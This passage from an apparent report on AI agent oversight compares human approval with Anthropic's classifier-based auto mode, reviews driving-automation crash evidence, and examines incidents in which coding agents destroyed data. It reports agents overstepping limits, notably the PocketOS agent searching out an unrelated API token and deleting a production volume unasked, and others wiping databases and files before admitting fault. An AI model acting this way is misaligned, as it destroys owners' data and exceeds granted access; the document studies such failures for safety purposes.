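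Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a separate model called a classifier evaluates risky actions before they run. According to the post, the classifier blocked 89% of the planted commands, and its performance did not decline over a session. Among real sessions that safety systems had flagged for review, severe unintended harm occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their tasks might explain part of the gap.

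Auto mode replaces a weak check with a stronger one, so the comparison does not show that approval steps are useless. In an earlier test, though, auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic says that auto mode is a big improvement for people who had switched approvals off, but arguably worse for those who check every action carefully.

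### Seconds, hours and the comparison with operators

The comparison with pilots and plant operators holds best for attention. People who approve an agent's commands see a long run of harmless requests with an occasional dangerous one, much like the subjects in the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited. They also lack situation awareness, because a request shows a command but not its consequences. The post on human approval gives the example of a user who cannot work out in a few seconds how many folders a complex deletion command would remove.

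The comparison is much weaker when it comes to time. An aircraft keeps flying while its crew works out what is wrong, but an agent that has asked for permission can wait for hours. A slow response then only delays the task, so the 12-second difference in the air traffic experiment would not matter. Supervisors also have plenty of time to catch many errors after the action. The programmer in the tidying example had two days to notice the missing settings, and could have compared the project with an earlier version, run its tests or asked a colleague.

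However, more time does not guarantee more attention. *Habituation at the Gate*, a 2026 study cited in *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, examined more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. Code reviewers can usually take as long as they need, but as they used the agents for longer, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The reviewers may have become careless, or the agents' code may have improved. Planting known errors in the code, as Anthropic did with commands, would help distinguish these explanations.

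Some agent errors leave a person even less time to react than a pilot has. The co-pilots of Air France 447 had most of a minute before the aircraft left its safe range. An agent can delete a database or send a thousand emails in a second or two, too fast for even a user watching closely to stop it. If nobody can undo the action, a human check can help only before it happens.

Supervisors' fading skill is less of a problem when an agent's actions can be rolled back than when someone has to rebuild what it damaged. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects has to fly the aircraft, whereas a programmer who notices a mistaken deletion may only have to restore a copy. Some supervisors of agents never had the skill in the first place. Pilots and nuclear operators are trained and licensed, but some people who approve an agent's commands have never been able to read them.

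People may do better when they review a plan instead of each command. In Anthropic's August figures, users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests. This fits the idea that people stay more engaged when they still have a say in which actions to take. But users may reject a plan simply because they want something different, and no one has reported testing how many users would catch dangerous steps planted in a plan.

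## Road vehicles: crash records at different levels of automation

Crash records show how often people get hurt, whereas experiments on supervision measure how people behave in a simulator or on a test task. Driving has the best records because cars at several levels of automation are in everyday use, and police and insurers record many of their crashes. If risk peaks at intermediate levels of automation, cars that steer themselves under a driver's supervision (SAE Level 2) should crash more often than both cars people drive by hand and cars that need no driver (Level 4).

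### Partial automation in Nissans and BMWs

*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) examines Level 2 systems, also called partial automation, which keep a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead. Cicchino did the study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. It covered Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017. Some of the cars had partial automation, some had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking, and some had neither.

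The crash data came from police reports in 17 US states between 2013 and 2022, and the mileage came from odometer readings. Cicchino counted only rear-end collisions and unintended lane departures, the crashes that partial automation might prevent. She adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the state and the model year. For BMWs, the study counted only lane departures, because those with partial automation also had better emergency braking.

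The table compares cars that had both partial automation and crash avoidance with cars that had only crash avoidance. A ratio below 1 means the cars with partial automation crashed less often per mile. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Cars and type of crash | Motorways and similar roads | Roads with limits of 35 mph or less |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, rear-end | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) | 0.57 (0.41–0.80) |
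| Nissan, lane departure | 0.75 (0.56–1.00) | 0.69 (0.51–0.93) |
| BMW, lane departure | 0.89 (0.68–1.17) | No significant difference |

On motorways, cars with Nissan's system had about a quarter fewer of these crashes. The gap was at least as large on slow roads, where drivers seldom use the system and its lane centring works only behind another car. Something else about the cars or their owners must therefore explain much of the difference. Better headlights may be part of the reason. According to IIHS (2024), Rogues of that age had poorly rated headlights unless the buyer chose a premium package, and cars with partial automation were more likely to have better ones. The gap in lane departures was largest after dark, as would be expected if headlights made a difference. Cicchino found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

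Emergency braking did much better. Nissans that had it, without any driving automation, ran into the car ahead about half as often as Nissans without it. Emergency braking needs nobody's approval, so a system can act on its own and still reduce crashes. However, it acts only for a moment, and the person does all the driving the rest of the time. Its mistakes may also do fairly little harm. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, ended that investigation because it had found little demonstrated hazard to drivers.

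The study did not prove that Level 2 systems reduce crashes, but it also provides no evidence that cars with them crash more, since none of the ratios in the table is above 1. It could not rule out more crashes either, because Cicchino knew which cars had the system but not when drivers switched it on. In an earlier field test, Volvo drivers used a similar system for an average of 8% to 20% of their motorway miles, depending on the version.

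If the BMW drivers used their systems for 20% of their miles, and those miles were otherwise as risky as the rest, a system that prevented every lane departure while it was on would give a ratio of 0.80. One that raised the rate of lane departures by 80% while it was on would give 1.16. The confidence interval for the BMWs includes both ratios. Nissan and BMW have also since replaced these early designs.

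### Investigations of supervised driving

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" does much more than those early systems. It follows a route, makes turns and responds to traffic lights, but the driver must supervise throughout, so it is still Level 2. NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million cars with the system in October 2025. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the regulator was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and moving into oncoming lanes. The reports included 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, the car entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. A year earlier, NHTSA had begun a similar investigation after four crashes in poor visibility.

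These reports show the kinds of error the system makes, but calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven. Estimating the miss probability *m* would require a count of the red lights at which a driver braked in time, which nobody kept. The reports do suggest how short the recovery window can be. A good driver-assistance system brakes earlier at some junctions than at others, so a driver may realise that the car will not stop only a second or two before it enters the junction.

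It can be difficult to tell whether the automation caused a crash. In June 2026, a Tesla ran into a house and killed a woman inside. *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that federal investigators found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down. People who override automation can therefore cause crashes. The loss formula leaves this risk out because *m* covers only the errors that a person fails to correct. Counting every crash that happened shortly after the automation was on as a software failure would wrongly include these crashes.

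There are no comparable crash rates for Level 3. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes such vehicles as very rare. This gap matters because Level 3 relies on a human fallback who is allowed not to pay attention. If there is a dangerous middle level of automation in driving, it could well be Level 3.

### Waymo's driverless cars

The best evidence on Level 4 comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

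The main difficulty was that companies and private drivers report very different incidents. During those years, companies had to report almost any contact to NHTSA, including one case in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Private drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the written account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring damage to costly sensors that an ordinary car doesn't have. If no two of the three researchers agreed on an answer, all three discussed the case. They counted "maybe" as yes.

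The researchers started with 1,692 records from all the companies that test or operate automated cars. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents, of which 736 were usable reports of crashes on public roads with the automation in control. The researchers judged 159 of these (22%) serious enough to report. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 of the 159, and 64 of those 89 crashes involved a Waymo car with no human driver in it.

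Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, and its vehicles rear-ended others 91% less often, although the last figure is based on only two crashes.

The result depends heavily on how the researchers read the crash accounts. Before they removed the minor incidents, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes, 83% more per mile than the human rate, which would have produced about 203. Waymo's advantage would disappear only if the researchers were wrong to remove 139 of the 308 crashes they excluded.

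An error that large is unlikely. Across all companies, only 16% of the excluded crashes showed any sign of police involvement. If the same share applies to Waymo's driverless cars, adding that share of its excluded crashes would still leave its crash rate about 44% below the human rate. The finding that Waymo's cars crash less is therefore much more reliable than the exact figure of 68%.

Waymo did best in Phoenix, where its crash rate was 76% below human drivers', followed by Los Angeles (71%) and San Francisco (35%). In Austin, its rate in the study was 3% above the human rate, but this was based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been about half the human rate, so the Austin result is almost no evidence either way.

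Fifty million miles is also too few to judge deaths. Waymo's driverless cars had no fatal crashes, but at the human rate they would have had about one, and with a rate that low there would be none about a third of the time by chance. Nearly half of the 64 crashes involved empty cars, which lowers the injury rate because there are fewer people to hurt. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a driverless car can do better than that average and still do worse than a careful driver. The cars also get some help from Waymo's remote staff.

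### Comparing the levels

In these records, partial automation has no clear effect on crashes, and Waymo's full automation is associated with far fewer. These results do not establish that partial automation is dangerous and full automation is safe, because the two studies compare very different things. Cicchino's main results come from motorways, which Teoh and colleagues excluded because Waymo did not yet carry passengers on them. Cicchino compared privately owned cars with similar cars that lacked one feature, while Teoh and colleagues compared a company's fleet, in areas the company chose, with everyone who drives there. If risk were highest at partial automation, Level 2 cars would also have to crash more than cars without automation, which Cicchino did not find.

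The records count against a simple version of the steady-rise claim, that a system with more permission is always riskier. Waymo's cars have far more permission than any Level 2 car and crash less than people do. The stricter version concerns a single system whose permission changes. Waymo could in principle provide a test of it, because the other 25 of its 89 reportable crashes happened while a person was supervising the automation. But the mileage Teoh and colleagues had from Waymo covers only driverless operation, so they could not calculate a crash rate for supervised driving. Even with the supervised mileage, the comparison would be imperfect, because a company is likely to supervise its cars most closely in new places or with new software.

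Level 4 does not guarantee any particular standard of safety either. Cruise, owned mainly by General Motors, also ran driverless taxis at Level 4, and 41 of its driverless crashes were serious enough to report. Cruise did not publish comparable mileage, so its crash rate is unknown.

### Tempe, 2018

Unlike crash rates, investigations of single crashes can show which stage of recovery failed. On 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was dark, and she was not at a crossing. The system was meant to drive its set route itself, with a paid supervisor in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, reconstructed what happened.

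| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 45 mph | Looks down towards a phone that is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 | Changes the classification repeatedly, including to "unknown object" and "bicyclist" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent but does not brake hard | Still looking down |
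| About 1 | Continues towards the pedestrian | Looks up |
| 0.02 | Continues towards the pedestrian | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph | |

Revising a wrong classification is a form of self-correction, but the repeated changes did particular harm because they made the system ignore evidence it needed. The system predicted an object's path from its classification and earlier positions. Each time it changed her classification, it ignored her earlier positions, which would have shown that she was walking across the road. According to *Blind Spot*, a short account of the crash, the system was still treating her as a stationary obstacle 1.5 seconds before impact and planned to steer around her.

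At 45 mph on a dry road, a car needs about 30 metres to stop under hard braking, and at that speed it covers 30 metres in a second and a half. The system therefore had about four seconds after first detecting the pedestrian when braking could have prevented the crash. If a person takes two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, the supervisor had one or two seconds to notice her. The NTSB concluded that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

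When the system detected the danger, its design prevented it from braking hard in the time left. Uber had ruled out emergency braking when it could only soften a collision, not prevent it, and left those situations to the human supervisor. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car. The system was allowed to drive at 45 mph at night, although its recovery from a late detection depended on one person.

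That person was a weak fallback, and Uber could have known it. The company filmed its supervisors but rarely checked the recordings. According to Fortune (2019), it had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash. The NTSB named the supervisor's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight and risk assessment among the contributing factors. The disabled braking, the single supervisor and the unchecked recordings all predated the crash, so Tempe is better evidence for the mismatch claim than an accident in which investigators infer poor recovery only from the outcome.

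### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car with nobody in the driver's seat, which then hit her. Cruise (2024) released a report that it and General Motors had commissioned from a law firm, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Parts of the analysis are blacked out, but it gives a detailed timeline.

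| Seconds from contact with the Cruise car | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, and this is the last moment at which braking could prevent contact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 mph and registers a collision from the side |
| +0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
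| +1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| +1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, dragging her underneath |
| +5.8 | A mismatch in its wheel speeds triggers an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

Exponent judged that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too. The car's own error came afterwards. Just before contact, the woman, whom the Nissan had already hit, was largely hidden from the car's laser sensors. They detected only a raised leg, so the software placed her at the side of the car when she was in front of it. A frontal collision with a person would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision triggered a milder response, in which the car pulls over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but because of a map error, the software did not accept its position as a suitable place to stop. If either the collision data or the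 map had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Pulling over is normally a sensible way to recover, because a car that stops in traffic can cause another crash. But it is safe only if the software has correctly identified what just happened. Exponent noted that a human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without looking. The car's left side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not track them.

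No remote supervisor could have prevented the second movement either. The car stood still for only about a twentieth of a second, and one remote operator recalled that it was already pulling over. A check on the car's wheels, unrelated to pedestrians, ended the dragging. The dragging would not have happened if the car had been set to stay still after hitting anyone until a person had checked the scene, though a car set this way would sometimes block a lane after a harmless bump.

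The two cars were supervised differently, but both were allowed to keep driving when they had badly misread the situation. This fits the mismatch claim, but two notorious crashes can't show how common such failures are. According to the Cruise report, the Cruise crash was the first in more than five million miles in which one of the company's cars injured a pedestrian.

The aftermath also shows how much outsiders depend on companies for information. Cruise's leaders knew by the next morning that the car had dragged the pedestrian, but staff did not mention it in their first meetings with state and federal regulators. They relied on a video to show the dragging, and poor internet connections may have kept the regulators from seeing the video properly. California suspended the company's permit for driverless cars three weeks later.

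### The cliff-edge principle

Young and Stanton (2023), in *To automate or not to automate*, argue that designers should avoid the middle levels of automation. Under their "cliff-edge" principle, a person stays in active control until automation can do the whole task with perfect reliability, and designers then move straight to full automation.

Young and Stanton would still use the technology in the meantime. For example, the sensors that let a car keep its distance automatically could instead tell the driver how fast the gap is closing. They also accept safety systems that stay in the background until needed, and automation of small tasks that need little conscious thought, such as stability control. The Nissan results are consistent with this advice, since emergency braking clearly helped and partial automation had no proven benefit beyond it. But the results do not show that partial automation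 made driving more dangerous, so the case for skipping Level 2 still depends mainly on experiments with supervisors.

One objection is that waiting leads to more deaths, because people also drive badly. Young and Stanton trace this argument to a 2015 blog post by Norman, whose earlier argument against automation of intermediate intelligence inspired their principle. They also cite Kalra and Groves, who estimated through modelling that automated cars only slightly safer than people could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years. Young and Stanton reply that such estimates may overlook the accidents that arise when people supervise machines, and that giving drivers better information could provide much of the same benefit.

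This reply works well for Level 2 but poorly for Level 4, where nobody in the car has to supervise. Waymo's cars are far from perfectly reliable, so applying the principle strictly would have kept them off the road. Human drivers with an average crash rate would have had about 139 more reportable crashes over the same 50 million miles. Young and Stanton expected full automation to take several decades. Waymo avoided much of that wait by limiting where its cars drive, which suggests that a company can fully automate driving in one district long before it can do so everywhere. A crash rate clearly below that of the drivers the cars replace would be a more defensible threshold than perfection, though regulators would have to decide whether to compare the cars with average drivers or with sober and attentive ones.

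The other objection is that developers have to learn to build full automation somewhere, and they do much of that learning on public roads with a supervisor in the car. Uber's car in Tempe was at this stage. Developers can do some of the work in simulation, or by running the software silently while a person drives, but neither fully shows how other road users will respond to a car that drives itself. Young and Stanton do not say how their principle applies to testing, and they leave the question of when it should apply to further debate.

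The claim that risk is concentrated in semi-autonomous systems could still hold for cars on sale to the public, with an exception for tests under much stricter supervision. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in each car and began monitoring supervisors' attention in real time. The NTSB regarded these changes as a start on fixing the company's poor oversight. It is hard to judge from the present records whether such measures make supervised testing safe enough. Teoh and colleagues recommend that federal rules require companies to report their mileage by month and place, with separate figures for supervised and driverless operation.

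## Accidents in which software agents destroyed data

When a software agent deletes a database, the public usually has only the owner's account, often a social media post written within hours, and perhaps a reply from a company whose product was involved. Injuries caused by driverless cars are better documented, in police reports, company filings and sometimes NTSB investigations. The accounts from owners and companies still contain details that experiments lack, such as what permissions people actually give their agents and which backups turn out to work.

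### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. Its founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of its April 2026 accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate set-up for trying out changes. When it ran into a login problem there, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (virtual disk) that PocketOS rented from the hosting company Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

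To do this, the agent searched for an API token, which works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the volume was gone, along with the company's live database and the backups stored on it.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. In the meantime, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

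Railway gave its account in an article by Abdelwahab on its blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts conflict on several points.

| Question | Crane | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Could the token have had narrower powers? | No, every token had full powers | Yes, but the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious |
| What happened to the backups? | They were in the same volume and went with it | The deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway also kept copies at another site |
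| What did PocketOS lose? | Three months of data | Nothing, once Railway had recovered the database |

Railway's account of the data loss is more reliable than Crane's, because Crane wrote before the recovery. Tom's Hardware also reported that Railway had restored the data, apparently in full. The disagreement about tokens is smaller than it looks, since narrower tokens could have existed without a customer realising it. Neither side is neutral, as Crane had already contacted lawyers and Railway was defending its product. Press reports added mistakes. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, correctly reports the recovery but says that Anthropic operates Cursor, when Anthropic only supplied the model.

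### The agent's mistake and Railway's design

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model writes such an explanation after the event, and it may not reflect what caused the action. Still, the agent could list the missing checks when asked, so it probably had the knowledge to avoid the error and did not use it.

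The agent also had written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user requested them. These did not limit its granted autonomy, because the token worked whether or not the agent followed them. Replit, another maker of coding agents, had a similar accident in July 2025. *AI Agent Guardrails That Work* (danilchenko) reports that Replit's agent destroyed a founder's database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software.

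Railway's design determined how much harm the mistake did. Volumes deleted from Railway's dashboard stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but the agent used an older programming interface that deleted them immediately, with no way to undo it. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have limited the accident to a short outage. A token that could only change domains would have blocked the request. Railway has since added the delay to the programming interface.

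PocketOS was also lucky that its agent deleted a whole volume, because Railway keeps snapshots for that kind of event. In a thread on Railway's support forum, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, another customer asked for the same rescue after accidentally deleting the contents of a live database. The reply was that the two cases were very different. This customer had deleted data inside a database, not the volume itself. If PocketOS's agent had emptied the tables and left the volume alone, it might have done more lasting damage.

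### A live database in place of a disposable one

In July 2026, a developer described on Reddit how Claude Opus 5 had wiped the database of a personal website. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report based on the post, the developer had connected the agent directly to the live database and allowed it to run commands and repair the database's structure without asking.

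While reworking some of the site's pages, the agent used Prisma, a database management tool, to compare two versions of the database's structure. The comparison requires a disposable "shadow" database, which Prisma empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead, so Prisma emptied it and began rebuilding it from outdated instructions.

The reset affected all 22 tables, including the site's users and reviews. Two disappeared entirely because the outdated instructions did not mention them. A few minutes later, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer that it had destroyed the database and was to blame. Supervisors would want an agent to report an error like this, but the report came too late to prevent the loss. The developer recovered most of the data from backups and other sources but still had to rebuild parts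 of the site.

An approval step might not have prevented this accident. The command was called "migrate diff", which sounds like a harmless comparison, and a reviewer would have had to know what Prisma does to a shadow database to see that the address after it was dangerous.

In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, published on Prisma's own blog, Madden (2026) argues that such accidents are failures of tools and not really of agents. Madden explains that Prisma's new version has no shadow database or reset command, so an agent could not repeat this particular mistake with it. That is an advantage because it protects users whichever model they run and however badly the model misunderstands the task.

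But Prisma was promoting the new version, and its argument goes too far. The July accident required both a tool that could empty databases and an agent that pointed it at the wrong database. Removing one dangerous command also does little to stop an agent like the one at PocketOS, which lacked the access it needed and searched for it. Limiting what the agent's login can do would address both cases.

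### Files on ordinary computers

The evidence is weaker for an accident in September 2026. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer alleged on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer has since deleted the post, and *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) notes that nobody has independently verified the story.

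The developer had reportedly told the agent, "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". Cross attributes the deletion to a Windows directory junction, which looks like a folder but leads to another folder. If a test copy contains a junction back to the original, a program that deletes the contents of the copy can delete those of the original too. The agent may therefore have followed the instruction as far as it could tell. A rule enforced by Windows, such as making the original files read-only for the agent, would not have depended on the agent knowing which files were the originals.

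The agent reportedly also destroyed the project's local Git history. Git records successive versions of a project so that developers can return to them. It normally keeps this record inside the project's own folder, so anything that can delete the project can delete its history too. Watching the screen would not have helped much either, because the agent deleted the whole project in 103 seconds, or about 470 files a second. A developer who stopped it after ten seconds would have lost about 4,700 files.

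In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that the agent deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. According to Говорит Москва's *Нейросеть Claude удалила годовые лекции профессора из Чикаго*, Baude returned to a message admitting the mistake.

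Baude recovered the files through the storage service Dropbox, which had kept earlier versions where, as Cross points out, Claude could not touch them. Baude was away from the screen the whole time, but this did not affect the outcome. The cause is still unclear because the model and the software that gave it access to the files are not public. The agent may have misread the request, or one of its tools may have malfunctioned.

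### A television season that no agent deleted

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* weeks before its premiere. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the finished edit. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show* (Gil, 2026) repeated the allegation in English.

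The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and said it did not know of any AI involvement, according to *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026). TV4 then investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the show by mistake, that a backup had failed, and that no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again, but the premiere moved to 2027.

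TV4 may have preferred a less embarrassing explanation, but it did investigate, and the allegation rests on anonymous sources. The allegation kept circulating after the correction. In *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, Prada (2026) gives TV4's explanation below the headline but blames an AI agent in the article itself.

The case is useful for comparison, although it was not an agent accident. A person had permission to delete the files and the backup did not work, which led to much the same kind of loss.

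### Why the cases look so alike

The agents at PocketOS, on the developer's website and on Baude's computer all acknowledged their mistakes only after they had done the damage. At PocketOS and on the website, the agent could delete far more than its task required. How much the owners recovered depended on whether a copy existed that the agent had not affected.

These similarities fit the mismatch claim, but the way accidents become public would produce them even if the claim were false. An agent with no access to live data cannot cause a newsworthy loss, so nearly every agent in the news will have had broad access. Owners who reverse a deletion in five minutes rarely post about it, which makes failed backups look more common than they are. When an agent deletes a folder without reporting it, the owner has no obvious way to tell what caused the loss, so agents that report their mistakes are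 probably over-represented. The tests described earlier suggest that many agents never detect their mistakes.

One serious loss drew no public replies when it was reported on Railway's support forum. The post, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* by johanstivenrengifo, describes asking Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. The agent reportedly deleted the database and its disk, which held about 400 megabytes of backups, and left an empty disk in their place. The cause is unclear. Abdelwahab writes that the agent holds every destructive operation for the user to review, so the user may have approved the deletion without realising it, or the safeguard may have failed.

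Of these cases, the PocketOS accident is the best evidence for the mismatch claim because, as at Tempe, the weaknesses existed before the accident. But one accident cannot show how much those weaknesses raised the risk, because thousands of other customers might have had equally powerful tokens that an agent could access and never lost anything.

Railway could test this better than anyone outside the company because it changed how deletion works for all its customers at once. It could count the volumes that customers delete through the API and then restore within 48 hours. Each would be an error that would have been much harder to reverse under the old design, and that nobody would otherwise hear about.

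### Why the counts give no accident rate

Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, tried to count such accidents for Cyera, a data-security company. They collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026 from incident databases, safety research, the security press and online forums. They sorted the records with Claude Opus 4.7 and reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 cases of damage by AI systems in business settings. Of these, 188 involved no outside attacker.

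Fewer than one record in twenty therefore remained after sorting. Counting all the raw records would have meant counting predictions as accidents. For example, one entry in a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, summarises a security company's warning about AI agents. The entry, *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026), states that the article it summarises does not report any actual harm.

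The smaller totals also have problems. Halamish and Tokarev divide their cases into 59 failures of access control, 22 exposures of data and 137 cases of real-world damage, including 65 deletions. These add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. In three of the incidents they describe, an agent stuck in a loop ran up a bill of $47,000, so they may have counted one story more than once. The exposure of customer records at Sears seems to have come from a badly configured database, and there is no sign that an agent was involved. They also say that PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Railway had recovered it a month before they wrote.

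Many of the examples also depend on a single person's word. In one, a user reported on the code-sharing site GitHub that Claude Code had deleted much of a Windows drive while left unwatched for about 40 minutes. The report may well be true, but "verified" is a strong word for one user's account. The count is more useful as a list of original reports to investigate than as a measurement. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page treats the PocketOS accident more carefully, grouping the reports under one incident and saying that the agent "reportedly" deleted the data.

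Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025, then a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents. More agents would have more accidents in total even if each run were no riskier. Journalists and forum users also became more interested in such accidents, which by itself would raise the count.

Calculating an accident rate requires the number of tasks agents carried out and the share of accidents that become public, and nobody has published either. If agents carried out a billion tasks in the period, and the 65 public deletions are all real and were the only ones, about one task in 15 million destroyed data. If agents carried out only 10 million tasks and one deletion in a hundred became public, the rate was about one in 1,500. The count is therefore compatible with rates that differ by a factor of 10,000.

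A company deciding whether to use an agent would also want to know how often people make the same mistakes in the same work. The firms that run agents could calculate at least the agents' error rate, because their logs include tasks completed without errors. Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode used such logs, but only from flagged sessions, so it can't be used to calculate a rate for ordinary use.

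## Settings in which a small error becomes a large loss

The agent at PocketOS sent one mistaken request, and the hosting company's design determined whether that request caused a short outage or deleted a database. The same agent, with the same error rate, can be nearly harmless in one setting and ruinous in another. Six properties of a setting can cause this difference, and each worsens particular factors in the loss formula, n × e × (1 − r) × m × L.

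### Six dangerous properties

An agent cannot recover from an error in an irreversible action, so r is 0 and m is 1 unless someone checks the action beforehand. If all the tidying agent's actions were irreversible and unchecked, both of its daily errors would do damage, and the cost in the earlier calculation would rise from about $90 to $1,000 a day.

A short recovery window mainly raises m. Suppose a supervisor takes ten minutes on average to notice, understand and correct an error, and response times follow an exponential distribution, so most are fairly quick and a few are very slow. The same supervisor would then miss a window of W minutes with probability exp(−W/10), which is 0.2% for an hour, 37% for ten minutes and 90% for one minute.

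Late or misleading feedback both lowers r and raises m, because agents and their supervisors often rely on the same signals. In *LH-Bench*, for example, coding agents recovered far less often when the feedback was ambiguous. Misleading feedback can also cause an agent to make a second error while trying to correct the first.

Tight coupling is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for parts that affect each other quickly, with little room to absorb a problem. The essay *when accidents are normal* quotes his definition, "no slack or buffer or give between two items". Tight coupling raises L because an error spreads, and m because it spreads fast. If an agent enters a wrong price and the shop's website updates overnight, staff have until the evening to correct it. If the website, the adverts and the stock-ordering system all read the price at once, the shop may have sold and reordered goods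 based on it within minutes.

Wide access raises L because an agent's access limits what one error can damage. It can also raise e by giving the agent more ways to go wrong. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on agents that help run computer networks and cloud services, and compares the evidence that they are safe with the authority people give them. It reports fairly strong evidence for agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change settings or act without a person in the loop.

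Many copies of an agent that share one flaw can fail together. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious failure on any day. If the failures are independent, about one copy fails per day. If the same event triggers a flaw that all the copies share, none fail on most days, but all 1,000 fail at once about every 1,000 days. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but the average loss is probably higher in the second, because staff who can handle one failure a day cannot handle 1,000.

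### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software made millions of trades that nobody had asked for. The official account is *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets.

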